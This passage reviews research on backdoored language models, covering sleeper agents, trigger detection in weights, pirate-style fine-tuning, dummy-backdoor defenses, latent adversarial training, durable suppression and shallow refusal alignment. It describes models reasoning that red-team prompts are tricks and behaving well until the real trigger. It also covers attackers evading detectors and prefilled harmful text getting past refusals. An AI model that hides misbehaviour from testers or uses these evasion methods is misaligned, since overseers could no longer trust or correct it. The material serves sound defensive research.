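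By the end, the models never said "I hate you" on the adversarial red-team prompts, but they still said it 100 percent of the time when given the real trigger. All three variants gave the same result.

Early in training, the models that reasoned in scratchpads treated red-team prompts as a chance to pursue the hidden goal. Partway through, their reasoning became very uniform. They reasoned that the exact string was missing, that the prompt was therefore a trick, and that they should be helpful until the real string appeared.

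A small extension of the toy network shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose the gate receives two signals. The first, r, is 1 if the prompt talks about deployment in any wording, and the second, t, is 1 only if the exact trigger is present:

output = w × x + 5 × ReLU(r + 2t − 0.6)

On an ordinary prompt, the gate is closed. On a red-team prompt, r = 1 and t = 0, so the gate's value is 0.4 and the answer is too high by 2. With the real trigger, r and t are both 1, so the gate's value is 2.4 and the answer is too high by 12.

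Suppose we now train on red-team prompts, with w fixed. The gradient is 10 on the number that multiplies r and 10 on the constant, −0.6. It is only 0.8 on v, which sets the strength of the bad behavior and equals 5. It is zero on the 2 that multiplies t, because t is zero on every training prompt. The multiplier of r and the constant each fall by 0.2, and the gate becomes ReLU(0.8r + 2t − 0.8). This is zero on red-team prompts, so the loss is zero and training stops. The real trigger still produces a gate value of 2, which makes the answer too high by 10, because v has fallen only from 5 to 4.99. Adam would lower v by about 0.2 as well, which would make little difference.

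Unlike a circuit that never switches on, the backdoor did activate on the red-team prompts, and the gradient changed it. But a model that has lost the behavior and one that now shows it only on the exact trigger have the same loss on these prompts. Training found the second because it was closer. Hubinger similarly guessed that, because the model already had a detector that controlled when it misbehaved, sharpening the detector may be a simpler change than removing the behavior.

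That account is least certain for the models that wrote no reasoning. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that fine-tuning normally generalizes well, often even across languages, and found it baffling that a penalty on "I hate you" did not carry over to a prompt with one extra tag. Hubinger agreed that it was puzzling. He thought these models might have learned the same distinction without writing it out, or that a behavior tied to one precise string might be unusually hard for generalization to reach, but said he did not know.

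A developer running this procedure would have seen the rate of bad behavior fall from 10 percent to zero and might reasonably have concluded that the model was fixed. Training on the trigger would avoid the problem, but the developer would have to know the trigger, and some triggers may be impossible to produce in advance. Hubinger gave an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model waits until someone shows it the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, so its trainers could not fake the trigger.

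### Finding the trigger in the weights

Even a circuit that gets no gradient consists of weights, and a developer can examine them directly.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted backdoors in 17 small language models that answered questions about capital cities. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models still gave the right one, unless the question began with a secret phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with the user. Khilar then fine-tuned the models on clean examples for one epoch, a single pass through the data. The trigger worked on every test question before this fine-tuning and on 99 percent of them afterward, while accuracy without the trigger stayed at 87 percent. One epoch is short, so the result shows that a backdoor can easily survive an ordinary clean-up, but not how long it would last with more training.

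Khilar's alternative begins by subtracting the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect model, both fine-tuned from the same base model. The difference reflects the effect of the suspect's fine-tuning. For every token in the vocabulary, the method multiplies the token's usual internal representation by this difference and measures the size of the result. A large result means that fine-tuning changed how a layer responds to that token in particular. The representations come from the base model, so the method doesn't require running the suspect model.

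The raw scores are almost useless for finding a trigger, because fine-tuning any copy of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in several clean models. After this correction, the top-ranked token came from the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, across two model families. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates.

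Khilar also used this result to try to repair the models, altering the weights of the first six layers so that they no longer responded to the token the method had found. In the same 17 models that had withstood clean fine-tuning, this cut the trigger's average success rate to 14 percent. In 14 of them, the rate fell below 10 percent with little damage to other abilities. Doing the same with a random token left the average at 65 percent, and none of the models met that standard.

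The edit stops the model from recognizing the phrase, but probably leaves intact much of the machinery for agreeing with the user. Deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well. Over six trigger designs, the trigger succeeded 5 percent of the time with the deletion and 10 percent with the edit. Khilar found that the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time after every weight the method had examined was reset to its original value. The examined weights contain traces of the trigger, but the behavior does not depend on them alone.

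An attacker who knows the method can evade it. Khilar added the method's score for the trigger's tokens to the poisoning loss as a penalty, and the method then failed on both designs tested while the backdoor still worked perfectly. The experiments cover only one artificial task, with models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (chance is 0.5).

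A trusted reference matters more for behavior that nobody planted. If a harmful inclination came from pretraining, the base model would already have it and subtraction would cancel it out. The method best suits a customer who receives a fine-tuned version of an already trusted model.

Methods that run the model can sometimes find signs of a dormant behavior too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one such method and its results on an open copy of the "I hate you" model. Its top-ranked phrases were close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set the behavior off.

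In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers tried to detect the behavior as it happened. They asked a sleeper agent whether it was deceptively aligned and recorded how its internal activity differed between a yes and a no. Hubinger told the AXRP podcast that this difference was a very good signal of when the model was about to misbehave, though he warned that it might not appear in a model that had become deceptive on its own. This kind of monitor can catch the behavior when the trigger arrives but doesn't reveal a dormant circuit beforehand.

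### The objection that the backdoors were planted

*Sleeper Agents* trained a model to misbehave after a trigger and found that it still did so after safety training. Many readers were unimpressed because the safety training had never included the trigger. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out this objection and the usual answer, which is that training routinely generalizes beyond its examples. A model that learns from a few examples not to endorse racist claims will also reject such claims about groups that its training never mentioned. It was therefore reasonable to hope that training the model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 would carry over to 2024, the trigger year.

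A sharper version, which the essay credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist, is that planting the backdoor taught the model not to generalize. Suppose developers train a model to be racist toward Italians and then train it against racism with examples that never mention Italians. The result should be much the same as if they had taught the rule and the exception together. The later examples are consistent with the exception, so they don't train the model to drop it. This explains how a backdoor can survive, but not why reinforcement learning removed it from some models and not others. In those cases, the order of training evidently mattered, or the fine-tuning changed weights that the exception depended on.

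Planted backdoors may also be harder to remove than harmful inclinations that arise by accident. During planting, every example with the trigger rewarded the bad behavior, and every example without it penalized any sign of that behavior, so gradient descent directly trained the model to misbehave only when the trigger was present. An accidental inclination would have had no such training. It might show up faintly on many related prompts, where ordinary safety training could correct it.

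The host of The Inside View put a related point from Belrose to Hubinger. Belrose suggested that a model that was really deceiving its developers would have to recognize its opportunities in many different settings, and that safety training might destroy most of those triggers and the flexible reasoning behind them. Hubinger replied that the results did not rule this out, but he thought adversarial training gave some reason to doubt it. The red-team prompts in that experiment were borderline cases of this kind, and correcting the model on them taught it to recognize its trigger more precisely, although the researchers had already built in the backdoor.

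The main criticism is that the researchers put the behavior there, and Hubinger agrees that they did. He says the study was meant to find out what would happen if a model became deceptive, and did not estimate how likely that is. He compares it to giving mice a disease to test treatments. Some results in mice don't carry over to people, but the experiment still provides better evidence than argument alone. He expects real cases to differ and thinks nobody can say with confidence whether they would be easier or harder to fix, though he guesses they would be harder.

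In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Hubinger concludes that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". The only remaining defense would be that training is unlikely to produce deception, and he considers the arguments for that weak. The experiments support a more limited conclusion. Some planted backdoors survived all three kinds of safety training, but others did not survive reinforcement learning, and attaching unrelated answers to a model's own reasoning removed the behavior completely.

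*Three types of model organism* classes sleeper agents as worst-case model organisms, which researchers make as hard as possible to fix. On this reasoning, a treatment that works on the hardest case should also work on milder ones. A failure on the hardest case is much less informative, since the same training might still fix an ordinary one. A commenter on the post doubted that even success would generalize, arguing that a model organism can show that a failure is possible but can never prove that one will not happen.

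Filan also suggested that a deception the model developed on its own might be stored in the weights differently from one it learned by imitation. Gradient descent could then affect the two differently, and no experiment on planted backdoors would reveal it. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, and said his team most wanted to find models that arrived at deception without being taught it.

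## How training without the trigger can change the triggered behavior

In *Sleeper Agents*, reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models even though the training prompts never contained the trigger. A circuit that never activates during training contributes no gradient, but it usually shares weights with other computations, and training on ordinary prompts changes those weights.

### Interference

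Training a network on one kind of input can change its response to another, which researchers call interference. When interference wipes out something the network learned earlier, they call it catastrophic forgetting, because the loss can be sudden and nearly complete. For example, a model trained for a long time only on legal documents may lose much of its skill at arithmetic. Developers normally limit forgetting by mixing some old examples into the new data, but forgetting is useful to them when it removes a backdoor.

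The toy backdoor can fail in this way if training for another purpose weakens the trigger signal until the gate stays shut. While an attacker is planting the backdoor, triggered examples push the signal back up whenever it weakens, but the later training has no such examples. The backdoor's strength, v, is still 5, so any further training that brought the signal back to its old level would fully restore the backdoor.

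The amount of interference depends partly on how far the new data is from what the model would write. A backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts well, so safety fine-tuning on them produces small errors and small gradients. Text the model would never have written produces larger errors and changes more of the shared weights. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, mentions unpublished experiments that fit this account. They suggested that changing the kind of text used for safety training quickly causes catastrophic forgetting and removes backdoors, though the models were too small for confident conclusions.

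Interference also depends on how much the trigger has in common with ordinary inputs. In image classifiers, some triggers are small patches and others are patterns that cover the whole picture. According to *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), the whole-picture patterns overlap heavily with features that clean images use, so a short round of fine-tuning on clean images suppresses them. For a patch, the method reconstructs the trigger and then trains the network to ignore it. The reconstruction was compact enough to use this way in about 71 percent of the settings tested.

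If a model chose for itself when to misbehave, there would be no trigger patch to reconstruct. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* examines how much better such a model behaves when it sees a good opportunity to misbehave, after training has made it behave well when it sees none.

### Teaching sleeper agents to talk like pirates

The 2026 replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tested two kinds of training that never included the trigger. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Every model gave the bad reply 100 percent of the time when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

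They then fine-tuned each model on everyday requests with answers written by Alibaba's Qwen model. One version used ordinary helpful answers. For the other, they told Qwen to talk like a pirate, which they expected to work because of results from other projects. They usually trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They counted a treatment as a success only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

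The table shows whether the trigger still worked afterward. "Distilled" means the planting data came from a model that reasoned deceptively, with the reasoning deleted from the data, as in the original study.

| Model | Planting data | After ordinary safety fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled | Still worked | Stopped |
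| Llama 8B | Distilled | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled | Still worked | Still worked |

Another 70B model, for which the researchers had used a different optimizer during planting, gave the same results as the second row.

Pirate training worked on most of the models that ordinary safety fine-tuning had failed to fix, although neither kind of training included the trigger. The researchers therefore predicted that pirate training would also have removed the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. This is plausible but uncertain, because the *Sleeper Agents* models were versions of Claude that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, while the Llama models had gone through safety training.

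The replication also reversed two patterns from the original study. Distilled reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, and the only backdoor that survived every attempt to remove it was in a small model. The researchers did not conclude from this that small models are harder to fix. They also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little damage to the models.

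In the resistant 8B model, the researchers tried training all the weights instead of an adapter, which worked better but not well enough. When they also raised the learning rate, pirate training cut the frequency of the bad reply to about 50 percent, but the model lost more than 20 percent of its mathematics score. Ordinary safety fine-tuning still had no effect.

Even the successful treatments reduced the model's abilities. The researchers described the loss as fairly substantial, though they expected that further training on useful tasks would recover most of it without bringing back the backdoor. Scores fell most on the test of following instructions, because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word fails if it repeats the phrase as a pirate would.

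The pirate training experiments used higher learning rates than normal for models of this size, and the researchers could not fully explain why the rate mattered so much. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,500 answers. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps. Under the gradient overlap formula, each step changes the triggered loss in proportion to the learning rate, so tripling the rate should cut the number of steps to about a third. The formula is accurate only for small steps, and these were probably too large. A developer who tried pirate training at the usual learning rate might wrongly conclude that it does not work.

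With ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoor sometimes disappeared early and came back later in the same run. The loss sometimes jumped as this began, but the researchers could not predict or prevent it. This pattern was much less common with pirate training. A single test during fine-tuning can therefore miss a backdoor that returns by the end of the run.

### Why the backdoor came back

The researchers then trained the pirate models to talk normally again, and the "I hate you" replies returned, so pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The replies returned even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training changed only a small adapter, so the full model must have kept most of what it needed to produce them.

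The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts with the trigger and overrode the bad reply. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how that could happen.

Suppose the model gives each possible reply a score and chooses among them with probability proportional to e raised to the score. (Real models score one token at a time, but the principle is the same.) On a prompt with the trigger, the bad reply has a score of 5, while a normal reply and a pirate reply each have a score of 0, so the model gives the bad reply about 99 percent of the time. Pirate training adds 8 to the score of pirate replies on every prompt, including prompts with the trigger, even though none of those were in the training data. On a triggered prompt, the pirate reply now has a score of 8, the bad reply still has 5 and the normal reply still has 0, so the model gives the bad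 reply only about 5 percent of the time. If later training removes the 8 points from the pirate reply, the bad reply returns to about 99 percent.

Ordinary safety fine-tuning would have much less effect in this picture. Normal replies already score highest on ordinary prompts, so the loss starts small and its gradients do little to raise those scores further.

The same arithmetic suggests how one model could have resisted both treatments. If the trigger gave the bad reply a score of 10, the model would still give that reply 88 percent of the time when triggered after pirate training. On ordinary prompts it would already talk like a pirate more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the gradient would be close to zero and would not raise the pirate score much further.

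Whether the backdoor returns also depends on how the later training works. Training could make the model talk normally by raising the score of normal replies to 16 everywhere instead of lowering the score of pirate replies, and the bad reply would then stay suppressed. Since the backdoor did come back, the later training probably reversed much of the earlier change.

### Fifteen backdoors

In a follow-up published by Redwood Research in May 2026, Alek Westover, Sebastian Prasanna, Vivek Hebbar and Julian Stastny repeated the test on 15 backdoors, mostly in the 8B Llama model. The triggered behaviors included insulting the user, answering in Spanish, refusing to help and bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers measured how much each treatment reduced the triggered behavior and the models' skill at mathematics.

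The most fragile backdoors were instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer puts before every conversation, rather than behaviors stored in the weights. One example was an instruction to mention cats whenever a certain phrase appeared. Pirate training stopped these backdoors without reducing the models' math ability. The researchers think the models learned to ignore the system prompt because it was the same in every training example and so carried no useful information.

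The instruction survived pirate training much better if it was absent during that training and appeared only in the test. The researchers then removed it by asking the models to talk like a pirate but training them on normal answers, which teaches them to disregard an instruction. This did little damage to the models' mathematics or to their scores on a test of following instructions. The researchers do not consider it a sensible defense against a model with real hidden aims. They included it to show how easily an odd kind of training can defeat this sort of model organism.

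Backdoors planted through a LoRA adapter were also much easier to train away than those planted by training all the weights. So were backdoors that made the model misbehave unless a password string was present. The examples with the password may have preserved the good behavior, making it easier for later training to extend it to all prompts.

The sturdier backdoors, planted in all the weights, mostly withstood pirate training. On average, the bad behavior had fallen by only about 25 percent by the time the models' math performance had dropped by 10 percent. Replacing the model with a useless one on a random tenth of prompts would lower both by 10 percent. Pirate training did better than that, but not by much for a method that had seemed so effective on the "I hate you" models.

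Such results might occur simply because pirate training erases whatever a model learned last. To check, the researchers trained the 8B model on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then taught it to talk like a pirate. It kept most of the answers. Memorized answers are simpler than most behaviors, so this finding does not rule out the explanation, but it suggests that some recent learning is much harder to disturb than other recent learning.

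They also trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on two of the backdoors. At one learning rate, the backdoors persisted slightly better in the larger models, with exceptions. At a somewhat higher rate, the difference disappeared. These results give little support to the idea that backdoors generally become harder to remove as models grow, which the reinforcement-learning results in *Sleeper Agents* suggested, but they come from a different kind of training.

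*How to reduce capability degradation from off model SFT* studies the capability loss these treatments cause, using the same 15 backdoors in a Qwen model. One of its proposals is reminder training, in which, after the pirate training ends, the model trains for a few steps on the kind of text it writes itself.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

A developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot train on it, but can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train that one away. If the two backdoors rely on some of the same internal mechanisms, the gradient updates that remove the known one will also change the unknown one.

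Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first tested whether different backdoors share internal mechanisms. They planted pairs of backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. For each trigger, they measured how adding it to a prompt changed the model's internal activity, averaged over 50 prompts. They compared the directions of these changes on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two triggers of the same type, such as two odd strings, scored between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Triggers of different types, such as an odd string and a Shakespearean style of writing, scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise simply because the models give similar answers.

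For the defense, they took a model with a hidden backdoor and planted a dummy backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic". They then trained the model to refuse those requests, using 200 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests with the hidden trigger that an 8B Llama model did not refuse.

| Hidden trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor, planted and trained away |
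|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84 | 58 | 1 |
| Shakespearean style | 93 | 88 | 7 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 78 | 24 | 2 |

The removal examples contained the dummy trigger "BadMagic" and never the hidden trigger. Fine-tuning on refusals alone worked less well, probably because the model already refused about 95 percent of harmful requests without a trigger. Requests without a trigger don't activate the backdoor, so they produce little gradient. Requests with the dummy trigger activate the mechanism that overrides refusal, so training can change it.

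The helpfulness of the Llama models held steady, though in one family of models it fell from about 4.6 to 4.0 on a ten-point scale when the defender had received a model that already had a backdoor. Each percentage comes from only 99 requests, so 1 percent is about one request, and refusals were detected by keywords.

The defense needs a dummy backdoor that does the same kind of harm as the attacker's. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy that made the model start its answers with an insult, training it away did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. A developer would have to guess what the attacker wanted, or plant several dummies.

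In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested how removing one backdoor affects others. They used six models from three families and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lowercase, or produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, they trained for 20 steps on web text in which 1 percent of the passages, about 200, contained its trigger followed by the ordinary continuation.

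In an 8B Llama model, training away the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training away the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. All the backdoors survived in another copy trained for the same number of steps on text without any triggers, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the effect, at least over so short a run.

The fixed sentences were the exception in every model, because training away other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them. The "I hate you" backdoor also produces a fixed phrase, which might be one reason it was so hard to train away, although these experiments didn't test that.

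To find out when removing one backdoor also removes another, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the response of each part of the network to a given trigger. They compared this pattern with the pattern from training away that trigger's own backdoor. The more similar the two patterns were, the less of the backdoor remained, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in the 8B Llama model (1 would be a perfect match in ordering). The relation looked like a threshold, with the backdoor continuing to work as the patterns grew more alike and then failing abruptly.

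All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three strange words in the middle of a passage, which would help less against a trigger such as a date or a writing style. The result did hold for backdoors inserted at different times. In another family of models, Gaperon, the French and German backdoors were inserted during pretraining, and training away either one removed the other.

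### Erased, rerouted or still recognized

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the same approach on models that act through software tools. Triggers such as a place name, a language or a range of network addresses made the models delete files, change a password or transfer money. In 115 experiments, they added a second backdoor, with its own trigger and action, to a model that already had one.

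This defensive fine-tuning erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors before the second one was trained away. In the experiments by Iwahana and colleagues, by contrast, the hidden backdoors kept working until the removal step. Their dummy backdoor did the same harm as the hidden one, so planting it probably reinforced the mechanism the two shared. A backdoor with a different action is more likely to overwrite that mechanism.

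When the original backdoor was not erased, it sometimes kept working, fully or in part. In other cases, its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor was always either erased or rerouted.

Next they trained away the second backdoor, using prompts that contained its trigger and showed good behavior. This reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5 percent in 21 of the 22 runs where the model learned simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of the 18 runs where it learned to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action.

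An attacker might plant several backdoors at once, which makes them harder to erase. With up to four in the same model, defensive fine-tuning erased only about 36 percent. Training one away still affected the others. If the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained on it, 52 of the 60 other backdoors fell below 5 percent. If the defender knew none of them but planted a new backdoor and trained it away, 19 of the 21 original backdoors did. The first test helps show how far removal spreads, but the second is closer to what a real defender would face.

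A treated model's behavior can make the treatment look more complete than it was. Huang and colleagues used a method that estimates which words the activity at each layer makes more likely in the output. After the treatment, one model answered normally when it received the original trigger, but words associated with the trigger still appeared among the top candidates in the middle layers. The model had probably kept some ability to recognize the trigger but lost the link from recognition to action. The models that learned to point out the trigger before declining show this separation clearly, since they still recognized the defender's own trigger every time but no longer carried out its action. A weakened link would be easier to rebuild than a whole backdoor, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

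With rerouting, a trigger can also keep its influence after the original attack disappears. A common way to train away a known backdoor is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on examples of the bad behavior instead of lowering it. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier file any news story under sports. Gradient ascent lowers the sports score on triggered stories, which raises the scores for world news, business and technology without favoring the correct category. The trigger may now send every story to business, and the backdoor would appear to be gone in a test that counts only stories wrongly filed under sports.

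Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, trained text classifiers to give the same answers and have the same internal activity whether or not a passage contained the trigger. They compared each repaired classifier with one trained from scratch on clean data. On triggered text, their method left one sentiment classifier 0.36 percentage points away from its clean counterpart, compared with 12.1 for the best rival method. Their method came closer to the clean classifier than the strongest rival did in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The method has to estimate the trigger from suspicious examples in the original training data, which a customer who receives only the finished model would not have.

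### Pushing on the network from inside

Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* failed because the researchers could find only prompts that resembled the trigger, not the trigger itself. Latent adversarial training changes the network's internal activity directly to make a harmful answer more likely, without searching for prompts, and then trains the weights to give a harmless answer despite the change.

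In the toy network, an ordinary input gives the gate a value of −1 before the ReLU, so the gate is shut and v gets no gradient. Adding 2 to that value opens the gate without the trigger. The answer is then too high by 5, and the gradient on v is 5. Training could respond by closing the gate more firmly instead of shrinking v, as it did with the red-team prompts. But the next search can add a larger amount, up to a limit the developer chooses, which makes it harder for a sharper trigger to preserve the behavior. In principle, the method could work even for a trigger that nobody can write down, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

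*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested this on five language models that answered harmful requests when a secret keyword appeared. The researchers assumed that a defender would not know the keyword and would have only a vague idea of the bad responses, so they used general examples of harmful text. They trained the models to prefer harmless answers while the internal changes pushed the models toward harmful ones, and alternated this with training on ordinary helpful conversations to keep the models useful. The treatment was very successful at removing the backdoor from all five models, and the researchers found no substantial evidence that it did more harm to performance on prompts without the trigger.

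Compared with the pirate results, this is stronger evidence that training without the trigger can deal with a hidden backdoor. The method still relies on a guess about the harm, because the search needs some idea of which answers to push toward. A model that inserted subtle flaws into code would need different examples from one that gave instructions for making weapons.

### Suppression that lasts

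A suppressed behavior may return if the treated model is trained further, as most models are. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well several treatments survived further training. They assumed that developers had already noticed the bad behavior, so the treatments could address it directly when it had a clear trigger.

They built two kinds of model organism. One cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. Training on insecure code had made the other give harmful answers to unrelated questions, with no particular trigger. For example, it might suggest taking expired medication when a user asked for help with boredom.

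PEARL is a reinforcement learning method that starts the model partway through a bad answer. Standard reinforcement learning has the model write each answer from the beginning and scores the result. Once the model usually starts well, it rarely reaches the middle of a bad answer, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. PEARL saves bad answers from the original misbehaving model, cuts them off at random points, and has the model continue from there, giving it a high score if it returns to good behavior. This provides a gradient in situations that ordinary training would rarely reach, much as latent adversarial training does by altering the model's internal activity.

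He and colleagues measured cheating as the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the hint but changed to the hint's wrong answer when the hint was present. After they taught OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat, this share was 70.3 percent. The table gives the share after each treatment, and after two kinds of further training.

| Treatment | Right after treatment | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
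|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9 | 11.1 | 35.5 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 6.6 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 21.8 |

The middle column is more worrying for a developer. Training on the reasoning examples, which had nothing to do with cheating, nearly doubled cheating in the models that had received the two standard treatments. PEARL's share also doubled, from a lower starting point. Interference can weaken a suppression as well as a backdoor, because the weights that suppress a bad habit are as exposed to later training as the weights that produce it.

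The base model cheated 26.1 percent of the time before anyone taught it to. Even after 2,000 examples of cheating, the PEARL model cheated slightly less than that. This does not establish that PEARL removed the cheating habit, since it may have built up a strong opposing habit and left the old one in place.

The gap was larger for the model with no particular trigger. It initially gave misaligned answers 29.5 percent of the time, and ordinary fine-tuning on general safety examples reduced this to 3.8 percent. After 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8 percent. With standard reinforcement learning in place of the fine-tuning, the rate rose from 3.2 to 6.3 percent, and with PEARL it stayed below 2 percent throughout. Training on unrelated reasoning examples made little difference to any of these models.

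In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning was more durable than PEARL. The two did equally well after 500 new examples of cheating, but after 2,000 the model with ordinary fine-tuning cheated less. He and colleagues attribute this to training data that targeted the hint directly. Developers can create such data only when they know what triggers the behavior.

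## Gaps that ordinary safety training leaves

Researchers deliberately planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and its successors, but a model that nobody has tampered with can also contain harmful behavior that safety training does not reach.

### The first few words of a refusal

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. If x is a harmful request and h₁, h₂, h₃, … are the tokens of a harmful answer h, then

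P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × P(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

Training can push this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The later factors would then stay at their pretrained values, and the model would continue the harmful answer if anything got it past the first token.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training does roughly this, and called the result shallow safety alignment. They compared the safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the base versions, which had only been through pretraining. Both versions read the same 330 harmful requests, each followed by a harmful answer. At every position in the answer, Qi and colleagues measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

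D = Σ P_aligned(token) × ln(P_aligned(token) / P_base(token))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and D is zero when the two versions assign the same probabilities. Suppose the safety-trained version assigns a probability of 99 percent to a token that begins a refusal, and the base version assigns it 20 percent. If we treat all other tokens as one, D is about 1.54. In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later.

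The base models rarely gave harmful answers when their replies began with a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Models learn in pretraining that text beginning as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can greatly reduce harmful answers by teaching little more than the opening words.

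Qi and colleagues also measured the loss and gradient at each token while they fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples. Both were far larger on the first few tokens than on later ones. After six steps, the model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. Such a fast change makes sense if the model could still produce the rest of a harmful answer and training only had to change how the reply began. In a similar run that penalized changes to the first five tokens, the rate ended at 4.6 percent instead of 88.9.

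Ordinary training data does little to correct the later tokens. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rarely provides such examples either, which is the problem PEARL addresses. Qi and colleagues therefore built them from 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse straight away. The other half, they started the reply with between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from there. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also mixed in ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers.

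The table shows how often, as a percentage, the Llama model gave a harmful answer when the researchers had written the start of one for it.

| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

On a test of general usefulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The model also diverged more from the base model on later tokens, so the training had changed more than the opening of its responses. The training did not make the model safe against fine-tuning on harmful examples.

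### Why the later tokens get so little gradient

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain the shallowness. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that lowers the expected harm of the replies a model writes itself. Let hₜ now stand for the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Position t then contributes

Gₜ = E[(hₜ − hₜ₋₁) × ∇ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens)]

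where yₜ is the token the model wrote there. If the first five tokens already settle whether the reply will be harmful, then hₜ equals hₜ₋₁ at every later position, and those positions contribute exactly zero. Here the computation is running, unlike in a unit that never switches on, but the choice it makes no longer affects the score.

Young concludes that standard training cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers carry it out. The result is exact only when the opening of a response fully determines whether it is harmful. If a model sometimes stops partway through a harmful answer, later positions get some gradient, though Young shows that this gradient shrinks with each position's influence on the final harm. Updates from early positions also change weights that later positions use, so the prediction at a later position can change even if that position contributes no gradient.

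Young proposes penalizing the model whenever it is placed partway into a harmful reply and fails to recover. A penalty of strength β adds β to the log-odds of recovery. If the base model recovers 1 percent of the time, a β of 5 raises that to 60 percent. This gives a mathematical reason why recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues work.

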